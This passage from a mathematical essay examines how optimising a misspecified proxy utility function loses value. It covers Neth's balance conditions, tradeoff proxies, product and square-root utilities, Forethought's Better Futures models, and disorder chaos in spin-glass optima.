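Whether this is a deterioration depends on the starting point. v falls from 6 to 4.25 if the start is (3, 3), which uses 16 of the 20 units of resources, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if the start is (2, 2). The floor on beauty limits how far v can fall. If beauty could go down to −10, happiness would rise by only another 0.07, but v would fall to about −5.7. A conference reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already made a related point, roughly summarising the theorem as a claim that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad.

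Optimising the proxy can raise v from its starting value and still give a poor result. If all feasible outcomes in Neth's example are equally likely, v averages about 3.81, so the retained value is (4.25 − 3.81)/(6.64 − 3.81), or about 0.15. This means that optimising the proxy achieves about 15 per cent of the possible improvement over a random outcome, whatever the starting point was.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible level. If v can never fall below some level, then every outcome is at least that good. The outcomes that satisfy the resource limit extend downwards forever once the floors are ignored, so the set is not compact. For example, replace v = x + y with

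v = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

This function always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks all outcomes as before. The proxy still ends at the same bad corner, but compactness no longer holds. Neth adds that unbounded utility functions cause problems for decisions under uncertainty, which makes it awkward for an account of proxies to require them.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness. The first, Minimal Balance, requires every feasible outcome that maximises v to have at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its floor, so no outcome can maximise both v and the proxy.

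In the example with 100 goods, suppose v counts only the last 50. Its optimum is to spend the whole budget on them, and Minimal Balance holds. If v instead counts all 100 equally, spending the whole budget on the first 50 is one of its optima, so Minimal Balance fails and the proxy does no harm.

Neither condition implies the other. The bounded utility function above satisfies Minimal Balance but not compactness. For the opposite case, Neth makes x require more resources by changing the limit to 2^(x + 3) + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and lets v = x + 2y. Compactness holds, but v is highest at x = 0 and y = 3.58. At that point, a unit of resources adds more to v when used for y than for x, so maximizing a proxy that counts only y also maximizes v.

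Minimal Balance depends only on where v is highest, so it still holds after any change to v that leaves the best outcomes the same. It doesn't measure the size of the loss, and it holds in the happiness and beauty example even when maximising the proxy improves on the starting point.

The second condition, Actual Balance, holds when some omitted feature starts above its floor and every feasible outcome with that feature at its floor is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy must then end in an outcome worse than doing nothing. In the happiness and beauty example, every outcome without beauty has a v of at most 4.25, so Actual Balance holds when the start is (3, 3) but fails when it is (2, 2).

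Neth's example is a university department that measures its research by the number of papers it publishes. At first, publishing more papers improves the research. Later, staff publish many variations on the same paper, and the significance of the papers drops towards its minimum. Actual Balance holds if no number of insignificant papers would be as good as the department's present output.

The condition nearly assumes the conclusion, since it states that outcomes without the omitted feature are worse than the start. It is useful only if there are independent grounds for believing this. Neth appeals to the idea that the present world is somewhat well-rounded and that there is some reason for the way things are. This is a plausible argument against abolishing something people value, but it is weaker when the optimiser also creates new resources.

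Suppose the limit in the example rises from 20 to 200 while the starting point remains (3, 3). Maximizing a proxy that counts only happiness now brings v to 7.64, above its starting value of 6, even with no beauty at all. Actual Balance therefore fails, although the result is still well below the best feasible v of 13.29. This happens once the limit exceeds 65. In the biologists' terms, enough acquisition can outweigh bad allocation when v gives weight to what the proxy produces. It never can in the example with 100 goods, because v gives no weight to the first 50.

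Neth separates these two comparisons by defining an ideal loss, measured from the best feasible outcome, and an actual loss, measured from the starting point. With the original limit of 20, the ideal loss is 6.64 − 4.25 = 2.40 (calculated before rounding), and the actual loss is 1.75 starting from (3, 3) and −0.25 starting from (2, 2). Finding and maximising the true utility function would be worthwhile as long as doing so used up no more utility than the ideal loss.

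All these results concern only where the optimisation ends, not how long v rises first or whether it rises at all. In the recommendation example, v rose by 4 before it fell, but another route could have lowered it immediately.

### Holding the omitted features still

Since the damage comes from taking resources away from omitted features, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider forbidding the machine to change those features at all. If the proxy scores the remaining features as v does, any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in v. In the recommendation example, holding diversity and well-being at 6 each lets the other two scores rise to 3.74 each, for a total of 19.5, close to the maximum of 20.

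People usually omit features because they can't measure or list them, and a machine cannot easily avoid changing something nobody has described to it.

The other proposed remedy is to change the proxy as the outcome changes. A feature's sensitivity is the extra utility from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that the increase uses. In the recommendation example, sensitivity is 1/(2 × score), so it starts at 0.25 for the two scores of 2 and about 0.083 for the two scores of 6. Moving resources to the more sensitive features raises v until all four scores are 5 and every sensitivity is 0.1. A proxy made of the first two scores is therefore a good guide up to this point and a bad one afterwards.

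Changing the proxy is not enough, because a badly behaved machine could sacrifice a large amount of an omitted feature for a tiny gain in the proxy. If the designers know nothing about how the machine will raise the proxy, switching it off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome. The machine is therefore assumed to be efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted features only to free resources for the ones in its proxy. With such a machine, raising a proxy made of the most sensitive features is guaranteed to improve v, as long as the changes are small enough.

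The method for reaching v's optimum combines both remedies. At each step, the proxy includes the most and least sensitive features, and the machine holds all the others constant. Besides compactness, the proof requires v to be concave, meaning its returns never increase, and the cost function to be convex.

Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature and its effect on the true utility, which they could not do in the first place. People could instead stop the machine whenever things seem to be getting worse, then try a better proxy. This is less demanding because they would need to know only whether v is rising or falling. Even that may be difficult if the damage appears late or has another cause, and the method does not guarantee the best outcome.

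### A proxy that values everything

Giving the proxy all the missing features may not fix its optimum. In the example with 100 goods, let u give each of the first 50 goods a weight of 1 and each of the others 0.01, and let v do the reverse. Both functions now give every good a positive weight, but u's optimum still puts the whole budget into the first 50 goods, where v is 0.01. The correlation over typical outcomes is 0.93, but the retained value is −0.32.

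*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general theorem about such proxies. Besides proxies that agree with the true utility on most outcomes, it studies "tradeoff proxies", which are continuous functions that increase with every feature that v values but may trade one feature for another at different rates than v does.

The theorem relies on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible outcomes at which no feature can rise unless another falls. A tradeoff proxy always has its optimum on the frontier, because anywhere else its value could be increased by raising one feature without lowering any other. Conversely, if the feasible set is bounded, every point on the frontier is the sole optimum of some tradeoff proxy. (If the feasible set does not include its boundary, the optimiser may only approach the point.) The worst outcome of optimising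 a tradeoff proxy is therefore the point on the frontier where v is lowest.

Of the six flats, only the Courtyard, the Terrace and the High Street flat are on the frontier, since each of the other three is smaller than the Terrace and no quieter. The tenant's utilities for the frontier flats are 10, 8 and 6. Whatever the exchange rate between size and quiet, an agent who values both will never choose the Basement, but may choose the High Street flat.

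The Terrace is a harder case, since no linear function makes it the sole optimum, but a function with a kink can do so. For each flat, subtract the Terrace's size and quiet from its own, take the smaller of the two differences, and add a tenth of their sum:

u = smaller difference + 0.1 × (sum of the differences)

The Terrace scores 0. The Courtyard is smaller by 1 and quieter by 3, so it scores −1 + 0.2 = −0.8. The High Street flat scores −3 − 0.2 = −3.2. The score rises with both size and quiet, but any shortfall from the Terrace lowers it much more than a gain raises it.

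With a curved frontier, a fixed factor like 0.1 may fail, because a tiny loss in one feature can sometimes allow a far larger gain in another. In their general proof, Cross and colleagues therefore construct a surface that touches the feasible set only at the chosen point, and they vary its distance from the set elsewhere. The proxy rates all points on this surface equally, and every outcome it ranks higher is infeasible.

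The paper's example is a machine that runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and optimizes for both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but lower satisfaction. Some tradeoff proxy has its optimum at the end of the frontier where the machine gives up satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible.

A tradeoff proxy can produce the worst feasible outcome only if some feasible outcome is neither better nor worse on all features than any other. Cross and colleagues give a tilted rhombus as an example and concede that such shapes are not very natural. Under an ordinary budget, spending nothing is also feasible, and it is worse than every point on the frontier.

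As Cross and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem shows that bad tradeoff proxies exist, but not that they are likely. In Neth's example with the original limit of 20, a proxy can take the form u = wx + y, where w is the weight on happiness relative to beauty and the true weight is 1.

| Weight on happiness, w | v at the proxy's optimum | Retained value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.64 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.47 | 0.94 |
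| 5 | 5.80 | 0.70 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0.15 |

Here, the proxy must overweight happiness nineteenfold before it does as badly as one that gives beauty no weight. With a straight budget of x + y ≤ 1, any w above 1 would eliminate beauty. That would not lower v if v still weighted the two equally, but if v gave beauty even slightly more weight than happiness, the point with no beauty would be the worst on the frontier.

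## How diminishing returns and complementary goods change the loss

In the happiness and beauty example, the utility functions were linear and the resource limit was curved. In this section, the utility functions are curved, and the limit is a budget of 1 divided among n equally priced goods. The loss depends on how quickly extra amounts of a good lose their value and on whether one good can make up for a lack of another.

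### Linear and square-root value

With a linear utility function, the optimum is the corner where the whole budget goes to the good with the largest weight. Suppose two goods have weights 1.01 and 1 in u, and 1 and 1.01 in v. The whole budget goes to the first good at u's optimum and to the second at v's, although the weights differ by only 1 per cent. At u's optimum, v is still at 99 per cent of its maximum.

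The loss is larger when the weights in u and v are unrelated. With 100 goods and all weights drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the good with the highest weight in u has a random weight in v, so maximizing u brings v to about half its maximum on average.

Usually the first unit of a good is worth more than the hundredth. Economists call this diminishing returns, and a square root is a simple way to model it:

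v = b₁√x₁ + b₂√x₂ + ... + bₙ√xₙ

Here xᵢ is the amount of good i, and all the weights are positive. Now substitute yᵢ = √xᵢ. The function becomes linear in the y's, and the budget becomes y₁² + ... + yₙ² ≤ 1, which is the part of a ball where no coordinate is negative. As on the whole ball, v is highest in the direction of its weights. Squaring the coordinates turns them back into amounts, so good i gets a share of the budget proportional to bᵢ². If u has the same form with weights aᵢ,

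v at u's optimum = cosine of the weights × maximum of v

In the example with two goods, u's optimum now splits the budget 50.5 to 49.5, and v is only 0.005 per cent below its maximum. With many goods and unrelated weights between 0 and 1, v reaches about three quarters of its maximum instead of half.

Similar weights keep the loss small only if both functions have diminishing returns. Suppose v is the sum of the square roots of the amounts of 100 goods, each with a weight of 1, while u is linear, with a weight of 1.01 on one good and 1 on the rest. With a budget of 1, maximising u puts everything into that one good, which makes v equal to 1. An even split would make v equal to 100 × √0.01, or 10. So v reaches only a tenth of its maximum, although the two functions have almost the same weights. With 10,000 goods, it would reach only a hundredth. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* describes a similar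 case, in which a mind shares nearly all human values except boredom and so replays a single optimised experience forever.

### Products

Some goods are complementary, which means that each is worth more when the others are plentiful. Multiplying the amounts captures this:

v = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × ... × xₙ^wₙ

Let W be the sum of the exponents, and let pᵢ = wᵢ/W. These pᵢ turn out to be the ideal shares of the budget. If the actual shares are qᵢ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far they are from the ideal:

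KL(p‖q) = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + ... + pₙ ln(pₙ/qₙ)

It is 0 when the two sets of shares are the same and positive otherwise. Taking logarithms of v at q and at p and subtracting gives the sum of wᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ), which is −W × KL(p‖q). Hence

fraction of the maximum kept = exp(−W × KL(p‖q))

Since the divergence is never negative, no other division of the budget can beat p.

If a good gets nothing, the divergence is infinite and v is 0, however plentiful the other goods are. Optimizing a proxy that omits even one good therefore loses all the value. Under the square-root function, leaving out one of 100 equally weighted goods loses only half a per cent of the value.

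Giving a good very little has a different effect from giving it nothing. If one of 100 equally important goods gets only a hundredth of its ideal share and the rest of that share is spread over the others, v keeps 2.7 per cent of its maximum when W = 100, but 96 per cent when W = 1. With W = 1, the neglected good would have to fall to about 3 × 10^−31 of its ideal share before v lost half its value.

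### One mistake, four losses

Suppose all 100 goods are equally important, but half of them get 1.5 times their ideal share and the other half get 0.5 times. A linear v loses nothing, because the goods are perfect substitutes. The square-root v keeps the average of √1.5 and √0.5, or 97 per cent. For the product, each good that gets too much can be paired with one that gets too little. If W is 100, every exponent is 1, so each pair multiplies v by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and all 50 pairs multiply it by 0.75^50, which is less than one millionth. If W is 1, every exponent is 0.01 and v keeps √0.75, or 87 per cent.

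| Form of v | Share of maximum kept, errors of 10% | Share kept, errors of 50% | Share kept by an average random division | Retained value, errors of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| Square root | 0.999 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Product, W = 1 | 0.995 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Product, W = 100 | 0.61 | 6 × 10^−7 | 2 × 10^−17 | 6 × 10^−7 |

The random divisions in the table spend the whole budget, with every division equally likely. Under the square-root function they already achieve 89 per cent on average, which makes 97 per cent less impressive. Measured from the average for random divisions, the square root and the product with W = 1 lose about the same.

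### What fixes the scale

The two products rank all outcomes identically, because one is the hundredth power of the other, so they have the same optimum and lead to the same choice from any list of outcomes that are certain. But the same mistake loses 13 per cent of the maximum under one product and nearly all of it under the other. Unlike a change of units, raising v to a power changes the retained value. A ranking alone therefore can't support a claim that some mistake loses "most of the value".

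The rest usually comes from attitudes to risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, they fix the person's utility function up to its unit and zero point. If the best outcome has a value of 1 and some much worse one has a value of 0, the value of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the much worse one otherwise.

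If utility is the product with W = 1, the misallocated budget is worth as much as an 87 per cent chance of the ideal one. Someone with W = 100 would trade the misallocated budget for a one-in-a-million chance of the ideal one, with nothing otherwise. They would also stake their entire budget on a 1 in 10^30 chance of doubling it, since doubling every amount multiplies v by 2^100. Hardly anyone is this fond of risk with their own money. Complementarity does not justify such a high W, because the goods are just as complementary when W is 1.

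### The model in *No Easy Eutopia*

In *No Easy Eutopia*, part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) apply this kind of scale to the future of humanity. Extinction has a value of 0, and a best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, has a value of 1. A future is "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, meaning it is better than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. They call a moral view "fussy" if mostly-great futures would be very rare (below 1 per cent, say) without a serious effort to bring about the best outcomes, and "easygoing" if they would be common.

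One of their arguments for fussiness is that the value of the future may be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A single factor near zero then makes the total value low, even if the others are high. For example, the numbers 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.021.

In their toy model, a future's value is the product of N independent factors, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average value is 2^−N. With five factors, the average is about 0.03, the 75th percentile is 0.034 and the 99.9th is 0.48. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile, where the value is 0.64. About 0.6 per cent of futures reach half of that, so the model counts as fussy. With four factors, the figure would be 1.5 per cent.

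These percentages depend heavily on the scale. Taking the fifth root of the product leaves the ranking of futures unchanged, but about 35 per cent of them then count as mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill support multiplication by pointing out that wealth is roughly lognormal, as a product of many factors would be. This is weak evidence about value, because money has its own scale. If utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, the same factors contribute to utility by addition. Their other example is a person whose life goes well except for chronic pain or severe depression, which may leave them nearer to the median life than to the best. This example is more relevant because one can at least ask what risks such a person would accept for a cure.

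We also can't infer from the average of 0.03 where another utility function has its optimum, because nobody in the toy model maximises anything. All five factors can approach 1 together, so any utility function that rises with every factor is highest in the same futures as v. Serious losses at the optimum require factors that compete for resources, or a u that ignores one of the factors or falls as it rises. The sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), warns against inferring that people will miss a target because it is narrow. For example, very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but engineers aim for those few.

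### Objections to the product

Factors between 0 and 1 cannot represent futures worse than extinction. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls this a major mistake, because humanity could spread suffering wildlife across the universe or mistreat digital minds on a vast scale. Allowing negative factors would not fix the model, since the product of two negative factors is positive. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explains that he and MacAskill left out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they think such futures are very unlikely. He also cautions that a future worth only a hundred-thousandth of the best could still be far better than the present world.

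Carl Shulman raised a different problem in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay. If value is a product of a great many factors, any improvement will leave many others wrong. Raising the future from 10^−10 to 10^−9 of the optimum is a tenfold gain, but it matters far less than protecting a future that was otherwise heading for the optimum. MacAskill replied that this holds for 100 factors but perhaps not for five.

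Moorhouse added that making the factors more correlated raises the expected value, even if no single factor improves on average. If the five factors in the toy model always moved together, the expected value would be 1/6 instead of 1/32. A society that is good at getting things right in general might produce this kind of correlation.

### When many outcomes are perfect

Returns can diminish all the way to zero, a condition called satiation. Suppose each of the 100 goods adds value only up to 0.005, half of an equal share. Every division that gives each good at least 0.005 then maximises v, and the other half of the budget can go anywhere. The division with the 50 per cent errors now loses no value, because the goods that got too little still got 0.005.

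Agreement becomes easier because u's optimum only has to land somewhere in this region. The region is still such a tiny part of the feasible set that a random division of the whole budget falls inside it with a probability of about 10^−30. But a square-root u whose weights are all fairly similar has its optimum there, whereas a linear u still puts everything into one good and reaches 1 per cent of v's maximum.

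Satiation in the total amount of good is more forgiving, because it does not matter how the total is made up. Moral views that put a low upper limit on total value might therefore seem easy to satisfy. If value is instead linear in resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value, based on Moorhouse and MacAskill's count of the galaxies humanity could affect.

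They argue that most views with an upper limit are fussy anyway. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, humanity can affect only a very short, almost straight stretch of the curve. If it applies to humanity's own contribution, the result depends on how the view combines good and bad things. Let f(x) = x/(1 + x) be the value of x units of good, and let one unit be a utopia around a single star, so that one such utopia is worth half the maximum. Take a civilisation of 10^22 stars, with a utopia around every star except one, where things are as bad as they are good around each of the others.

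- Subtracting the bad before applying f gives a value of almost exactly 1.
- Applying f to the good and the bad separately, then subtracting, gives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

If goods and bads are treated separately, one bad star in 10^22 removes half of all achievable value. Moorhouse and MacAskill still find this method more natural than subtracting bads from goods first. They object that, with subtraction first, if a million galaxies of good exactly balanced a million galaxies of bad, adding one utopia around one star would lift the future from as bad as extinction to mostly great. The objection is fair, but losing half the achievable value to a single star is at least as strange, so the example gives little reason to prefer either method.

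A separate limit on each kind of good penalises concentration, which is the opposite of the effect of a limit on the total. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), MacAskill proposes that further copies of similar experiences add less and less value. His toy version has nine types of experience in a three-by-three grid. Most types contribute to their own cell and its neighbours, and the value of a cell with total x is x/(1 + x). Endless copies of one experience can add value to at most six cells, so their value stays below 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

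A linear u would therefore keep up to two thirds of the maximum here, but far less if there were many more types and each reached only its closest neighbours. In a second post, *The Saturation View*, MacAskill concludes that the best futures would remain a very narrow target. Even a future full of joyful and diverse human-like lives might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if it left out most other kinds of mind. The size of that fraction depends on how much of the grid those other minds occupy, which he leaves to moral judgement.

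## Utility functions with many separate peaks

If a utility function is linear, a sum of square roots or a product, someone who keeps making small improvements within a budget eventually reaches the best outcome. This can fail when the same change helps or hurts depending on the other features. The function may then have many peaks, which are outcomes that no single change improves, and only the highest is the optimum.

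### Four people in two offices

Suppose a manager divides Ann, Ben, Cat and Dan between two offices. Each pair has a score for how well they work together, which is added to the total if they share an office and subtracted if they do not. A second manager gives the same scores except for one pair.

| Pair | Score in u | Score in v |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 5 | 5 |
| Cat and Dan | 5 | 5 |
| Ann and Cat | 5 | 5 |
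| Ben and Dan | 4 | 6 |
| Ann and Dan | −6 | −6 |
| Ben and Cat | −6 | −6 |

How good either office is for Ann depends only on who else is there. The first manager's function has three peaks. Putting Ann with Ben and Cat with Dan scores 13, putting Ann with Cat and Ben with Dan scores 11, and putting all four together scores 7. Moving any one person from any of these peaks lowers the total to 1 or less.

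The second manager gives the first division 11 and the second 13, so the optimum changes and two of the four people swap offices. The average over all divisions is 0, so the retained value is 11/13, or 0.85, while the correlation between the two functions is 0.99. If the second manager had given Ben and Dan 5.1 instead of 6, the managers would have disagreed less and the retained value would have been 0.98, but the same two people would have swapped, so the optimum would have moved just as far.

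### Random functions with many interactions

For n people, let σᵢ be 1 if person i is in the first office and −1 if they are in the second. The total is the sum of gᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ over all pairs, where gᵢⱼ is the pair's score. If the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, this is the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model. David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick introduced it in 1975 to describe spin glasses, alloys with disordered magnetism.

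The mixed even p-spin model also allows interactions in groups of four, six or more:

u(σ) = sum over even p of cₚ × n^(−(p−1)/2) × sum over groups of p features of g × (product of the σ's in the group)

Each group has its own random weight g, and cₚ sets how much groups of size p matter. The power of n makes the maximum grow in proportion to n. Because every group has an even size, flipping the sign of every feature leaves u unchanged, so the optima come in opposite pairs.

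The overlap of two outcomes is the share of features on which they agree minus the share on which they differ:

overlap = (σ₁σ′₁ + σ₂σ′₂ + ... + σₙσ′ₙ) / n

The overlap between two outcomes is 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are opposites. It is 0 if they differ on half the features, in which case they are perpendicular as vectors. Two random outcomes have an overlap close to 0 when n is large. The two managers' favourite divisions have an overlap of exactly 0.

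Chen, Handschy and Lerman (2017), in *On the energy landscape of the mixed even p-spin model*, compare the optima of two correlated functions of this kind. They draw three independent functions A, B and C from the model and set

u = √t A + √(1 − t) B

v = √t A + √(1 − t) C

The correlation between u and v is then t. They prove that for every t strictly between 0 and 1 and every ε > 0, there is a constant K such that

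P(|overlap of the two optima| ≥ ε) ≤ K exp(−n/K)

So even if t is 0.999999, the optima become perpendicular as n grows, with exponentially rare exceptions. Physicists call this extreme sensitivity "disorder chaos". The absolute value is needed because the opposite of each optimum is equally good.

The theorem fixes t first and then lets n grow. This order matters because, for any fixed n, two functions with t close enough to 1 will usually still have the same optima. K depends on t and ε, and the theorem does not give its size.

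A second theorem in the paper shows that, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast, at least exp(n/K) outcomes have values within εn of the maximum and pairwise overlaps between −ε and ε. The number of near-optimal outcomes with almost nothing in common therefore grows exponentially with the number of features.

### Why a small change picks a different winner

As in the Gaussian rule for lists, v can be split into a part that follows u and an independent part w with the same distribution:

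v = tu + √(1 − t²) w

If t is 0.99, the weights on u and w are 0.99 and about 0.14. For large n, the maxima of u, v and w are nearly equal, so we call them all M. At u's optimum, w is close to 0, so v is about 0.99M. At v's optimum, u is about 0.99M by symmetry, and w must be about 0.14M for v to reach M, since 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.14 × 0.14 is about 1.

The new optimum therefore has a 1 per cent lower u but a higher w. The old optimum is a single outcome with an ordinary w, while exponentially many outcomes are only about 1 per cent worse by u. Their values of w are nearly independent when they have little overlap, so some of them will have a w high enough to make up for the lower u. *A Simple Approach to the Complexity of Mean Field Ising Spin Glasses* (2026) briefly gives the same explanation, that after a slight change in the weights, one of the many competing outcomes becomes narrowly better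 than the old optimum.

The same arithmetic applies to linear functions, but their near-optimal outcomes are all close together. Chatterjee (2009) points out in *Disorder chaos and multiple valleys in spin glasses* that any outcome with utility close to the maximum of a random linear function must agree with the optimum on nearly all features. The next table compares the earlier results for linear functions on the cube with those for even p-spin functions.

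| Correlation | Features that differ, linear functions | Features that differ, even p-spin functions | Average retained value, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 50% | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 14.4% | 50% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The figures are limits for large n.

The proof reverses the order of this explanation. Chen and colleagues consider all pairs of outcomes whose overlap is at least ε in absolute value. They show that the largest sum of u at one outcome and v at the other is below the sum of the two functions' maxima by an amount proportional to n. The optima of u and v reach both maxima, so their overlap must be less than ε in absolute value.

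The many rivals then follow from an argument by Chatterjee. If we change u slightly in many independent ways, chaos makes the optima of the changed functions nearly perpendicular to each other. At each of these optima, the original u is still close to its maximum, because the functions are almost the same. With n features, his version guarantees a number of rivals that grows only like (ln n)^(1/8), which is two for a million features. Chen and colleagues obtained exponential growth by proving chaos at the optimum itself, with exponentially small exceptions.

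### Far apart but nearly as good

The Gaussian rule holds for these functions, so the expected value of v at u's optimum is t times the expected maximum of v. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, the maximum is about 1.08√n standard deviations above the average, or 108 for 10,000 features. If t is 0.9, u's optimum is about 97 standard deviations above average on v. Yet u's optimum agrees with v's optimum on only about half the features, as a random outcome would.

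The retained value also varies little between pairs of functions, with a standard deviation of about √(1 − t²)/(1.08√n), or 0.004 in this example. Distance from the ideal would be a very misleading measure of the result here, because it is the same whether t is 0.99 or 0.01.

As before, the rule requires u and v to have the same covariance structure and the rest of v to be independent of u. Both conditions hold here by construction. The result is an average over random draws, so a v designed to be low at u's optimum can be much lower there than this average.

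The rule applies even if a search does not find the highest peak of u. Any outcome chosen by looking only at u has an expected v of t times its u. If a search gets stuck on a lower peak, where u is 90 per cent of its maximum, the expected v is 0.9t times the maximum of u. This matters in practice because an exhaustive search soon becomes impossible as the number of features grows.

Although the location of the maximum is unstable, its height is unusually stable. If u has variance 1 at each outcome, then

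variance of the maximum = average over t from 0 to 1 of the expected correlation between u's values at the two optima

For linear functions on yes-or-no features, this correlation equals the overlap, and the average is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. With only pair interactions, the correlation equals the overlap squared, which tends to 0 for every t below 1, so the variance of the maximum also tends to 0. Chatterjee calls this superconcentration and proves that it goes together with chaos.

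### A part that both functions share

Now suppose u and v also share a linear part, which adds h for every feature equal to 1 and subtracts h for every feature equal to −1. In the offices example, both managers might prefer to put people in the first office, other things being equal. Physicists call this linear part an external field, after the magnetic field that would pull all the spins in one direction.

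The shared part breaks the tie between opposites and gives the optima something in common. Chen and colleagues prove that, for every t between 0 and 1, the overlap between the optima approaches a positive constant as the problem grows. This constant is below a limit q, which is less than 1 and depends on h but not on t. So even as t approaches 1, the optima of very large problems differ on at least a fraction (1 − q)/2 of the features.

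The effect of a shared part is easier to calculate when features can take any values whose squares add up to n, so that the outcomes form a sphere. Chen and Sen (2018), in *Parisi formula, disorder chaos and fluctuation for the ground state energy*, derive an equation for the overlap in this case. When only pairs interact, with a random part of variance n/2 at each outcome, the solution is

overlap = h² / (1 + h² − t)

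| h | Share of u's variance from the shared linear part | Overlap, t = 0.9 | Overlap, t = 0.99 | Retained value, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

A shared linear part that supplies only 2 per cent of the variance raises the overlap from 0 to 0.5 when t is 0.99. In this version, unlike the one with yes-or-no features, the optima merge as t approaches 1, provided h is not 0.

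The retained value in the last column is (t + h²)/(1 + h²). This follows from applying the Gaussian rule to the random part alone, since u's optimum keeps its full score on the shared part. The shared part strongly affects where the optima lie but has a much smaller effect on how much value is lost.

### Which problems have stable optima

Large problems do not always behave chaotically. Chatterjee and Ray (2024), in *On the stability of solutions to random optimization problems under small perturbations*, describe two opposite properties. A problem has an almost essentially unique optimum if, however large the problem is, every solution that differs from the optimum by a fixed fraction is also worse by a fixed fraction. A problem has multiple valleys (or peaks, when maximising) if many solutions are nearly optimal and a fixed distance apart.

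David Aldous proved the first property for the random assignment problem, in which n workers must fill n jobs at the lowest total cost and each pairing of a worker with a job has a random cost. Suppose u and v disagree about each cost by at most 1 per cent. The assignment that is cheapest under v then costs at most about 2 per cent more under u than the cheapest assignment under u. If the disagreement is small enough, the two assignments therefore give nearly all workers the same jobs. The minimum spanning tree, the cheapest network that connects a set of points, has the same property, and Aldous conjectured that the shortest tour through random points on a map does too.

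The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model has multiple valleys, and so does the problem of finding the path with the lowest total weight through a field of random weights. The total weight of a path is the sum of the weights along it, just as the total weight of an assignment is the sum of the weights of its pairings. Whether a function has interaction terms is therefore not enough to tell whether its optimum is stable.

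The number of peaks isn't enough to predict chaos either. Without a shared linear part, a random sum of pair interactions on a sphere has only two peaks, the top eigenvector of the matrix of weights and its negative. Chen and Sen's theorem still shows that the optima of two such functions become perpendicular whenever t is between 0 and 1. The existence of very different outcomes that are almost as good as the optimum is enough for chaos, even if those outcomes aren't peaks.

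Chatterjee and Ray's own theorems concern much smaller changes. In the tour problem, they move one of the n points at a time to a new random place, which gives n new problems, each with its own shortest tour. Most of these tours are close to one of a limited number of tours, and that number does not grow with n. They prove the same for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model when the interactions of one feature at a time are replaced. This is consistent with the chaos theorem, because with 10,000 features, one feature's interactions are only 0.02 per cent of the total, whereas in the chaos theorem every weight changes by a fixed proportion.

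Stability can also depend on how one compares the optima. In the Edwards–Anderson model, each feature interacts with only a few others. Chatterjee counts two optima as agreeing on an interacting pair if its two features match in both optima or in neither. He proves that the optima agree on more pairs than chance would predict, by a margin that depends on the size of the change and the number of interactions per feature but not on n. Two managers whose staff each work with only a few colleagues would therefore agree to some extent about which colleagues to put in the same office, even if their lists for each office looked unrelated.

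### Landscapes small enough to search completely

The chaos theorems describe what happens as n grows without limit. Exhaustive searches of the NK-landscape, a model from evolutionary biology, show what happens with a small number of features. The model has N yes-or-no features, and each contributes a number between 0 and 1 that depends on its own state and the states of K others. A table of random numbers gives the contribution for each of the 2^(K+1) combinations of states, and an outcome's score is the average of the N contributions. With K = 0, the function is linear and has one peak. With K = N − 1, changing any feature replaces every contribution, and there are very many peaks. *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys* (Chatterjee, 2008) proves chaos for this model, among others.

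Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012), in *Analyzing the Effect of Objective Correlation on the Efficient Set of MNK-Landscapes*, constructed several correlated functions of this type. The functions share a pattern of interactions, and corresponding entries in their tables have correlation ρ, so the functions also have an average correlation of ρ. The researchers set N to 18, generated 30 landscapes for each combination of settings and examined all 262,144 outcomes of each landscape.

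They counted the outcomes on the Pareto frontier. Barring ties, two functions have the same optimum exactly when the frontier has a single outcome, because a shared optimum beats every other outcome on both functions. As the correlation between functions rose, the frontier shrank. With two functions, it went from very roughly 26 outcomes when the correlation was strongly negative to about 3 when it was strongly positive. With five, it went from some 26,000 at a correlation of −0.2 to about 3 when the correlation was strongly positive. K had little effect on these numbers.

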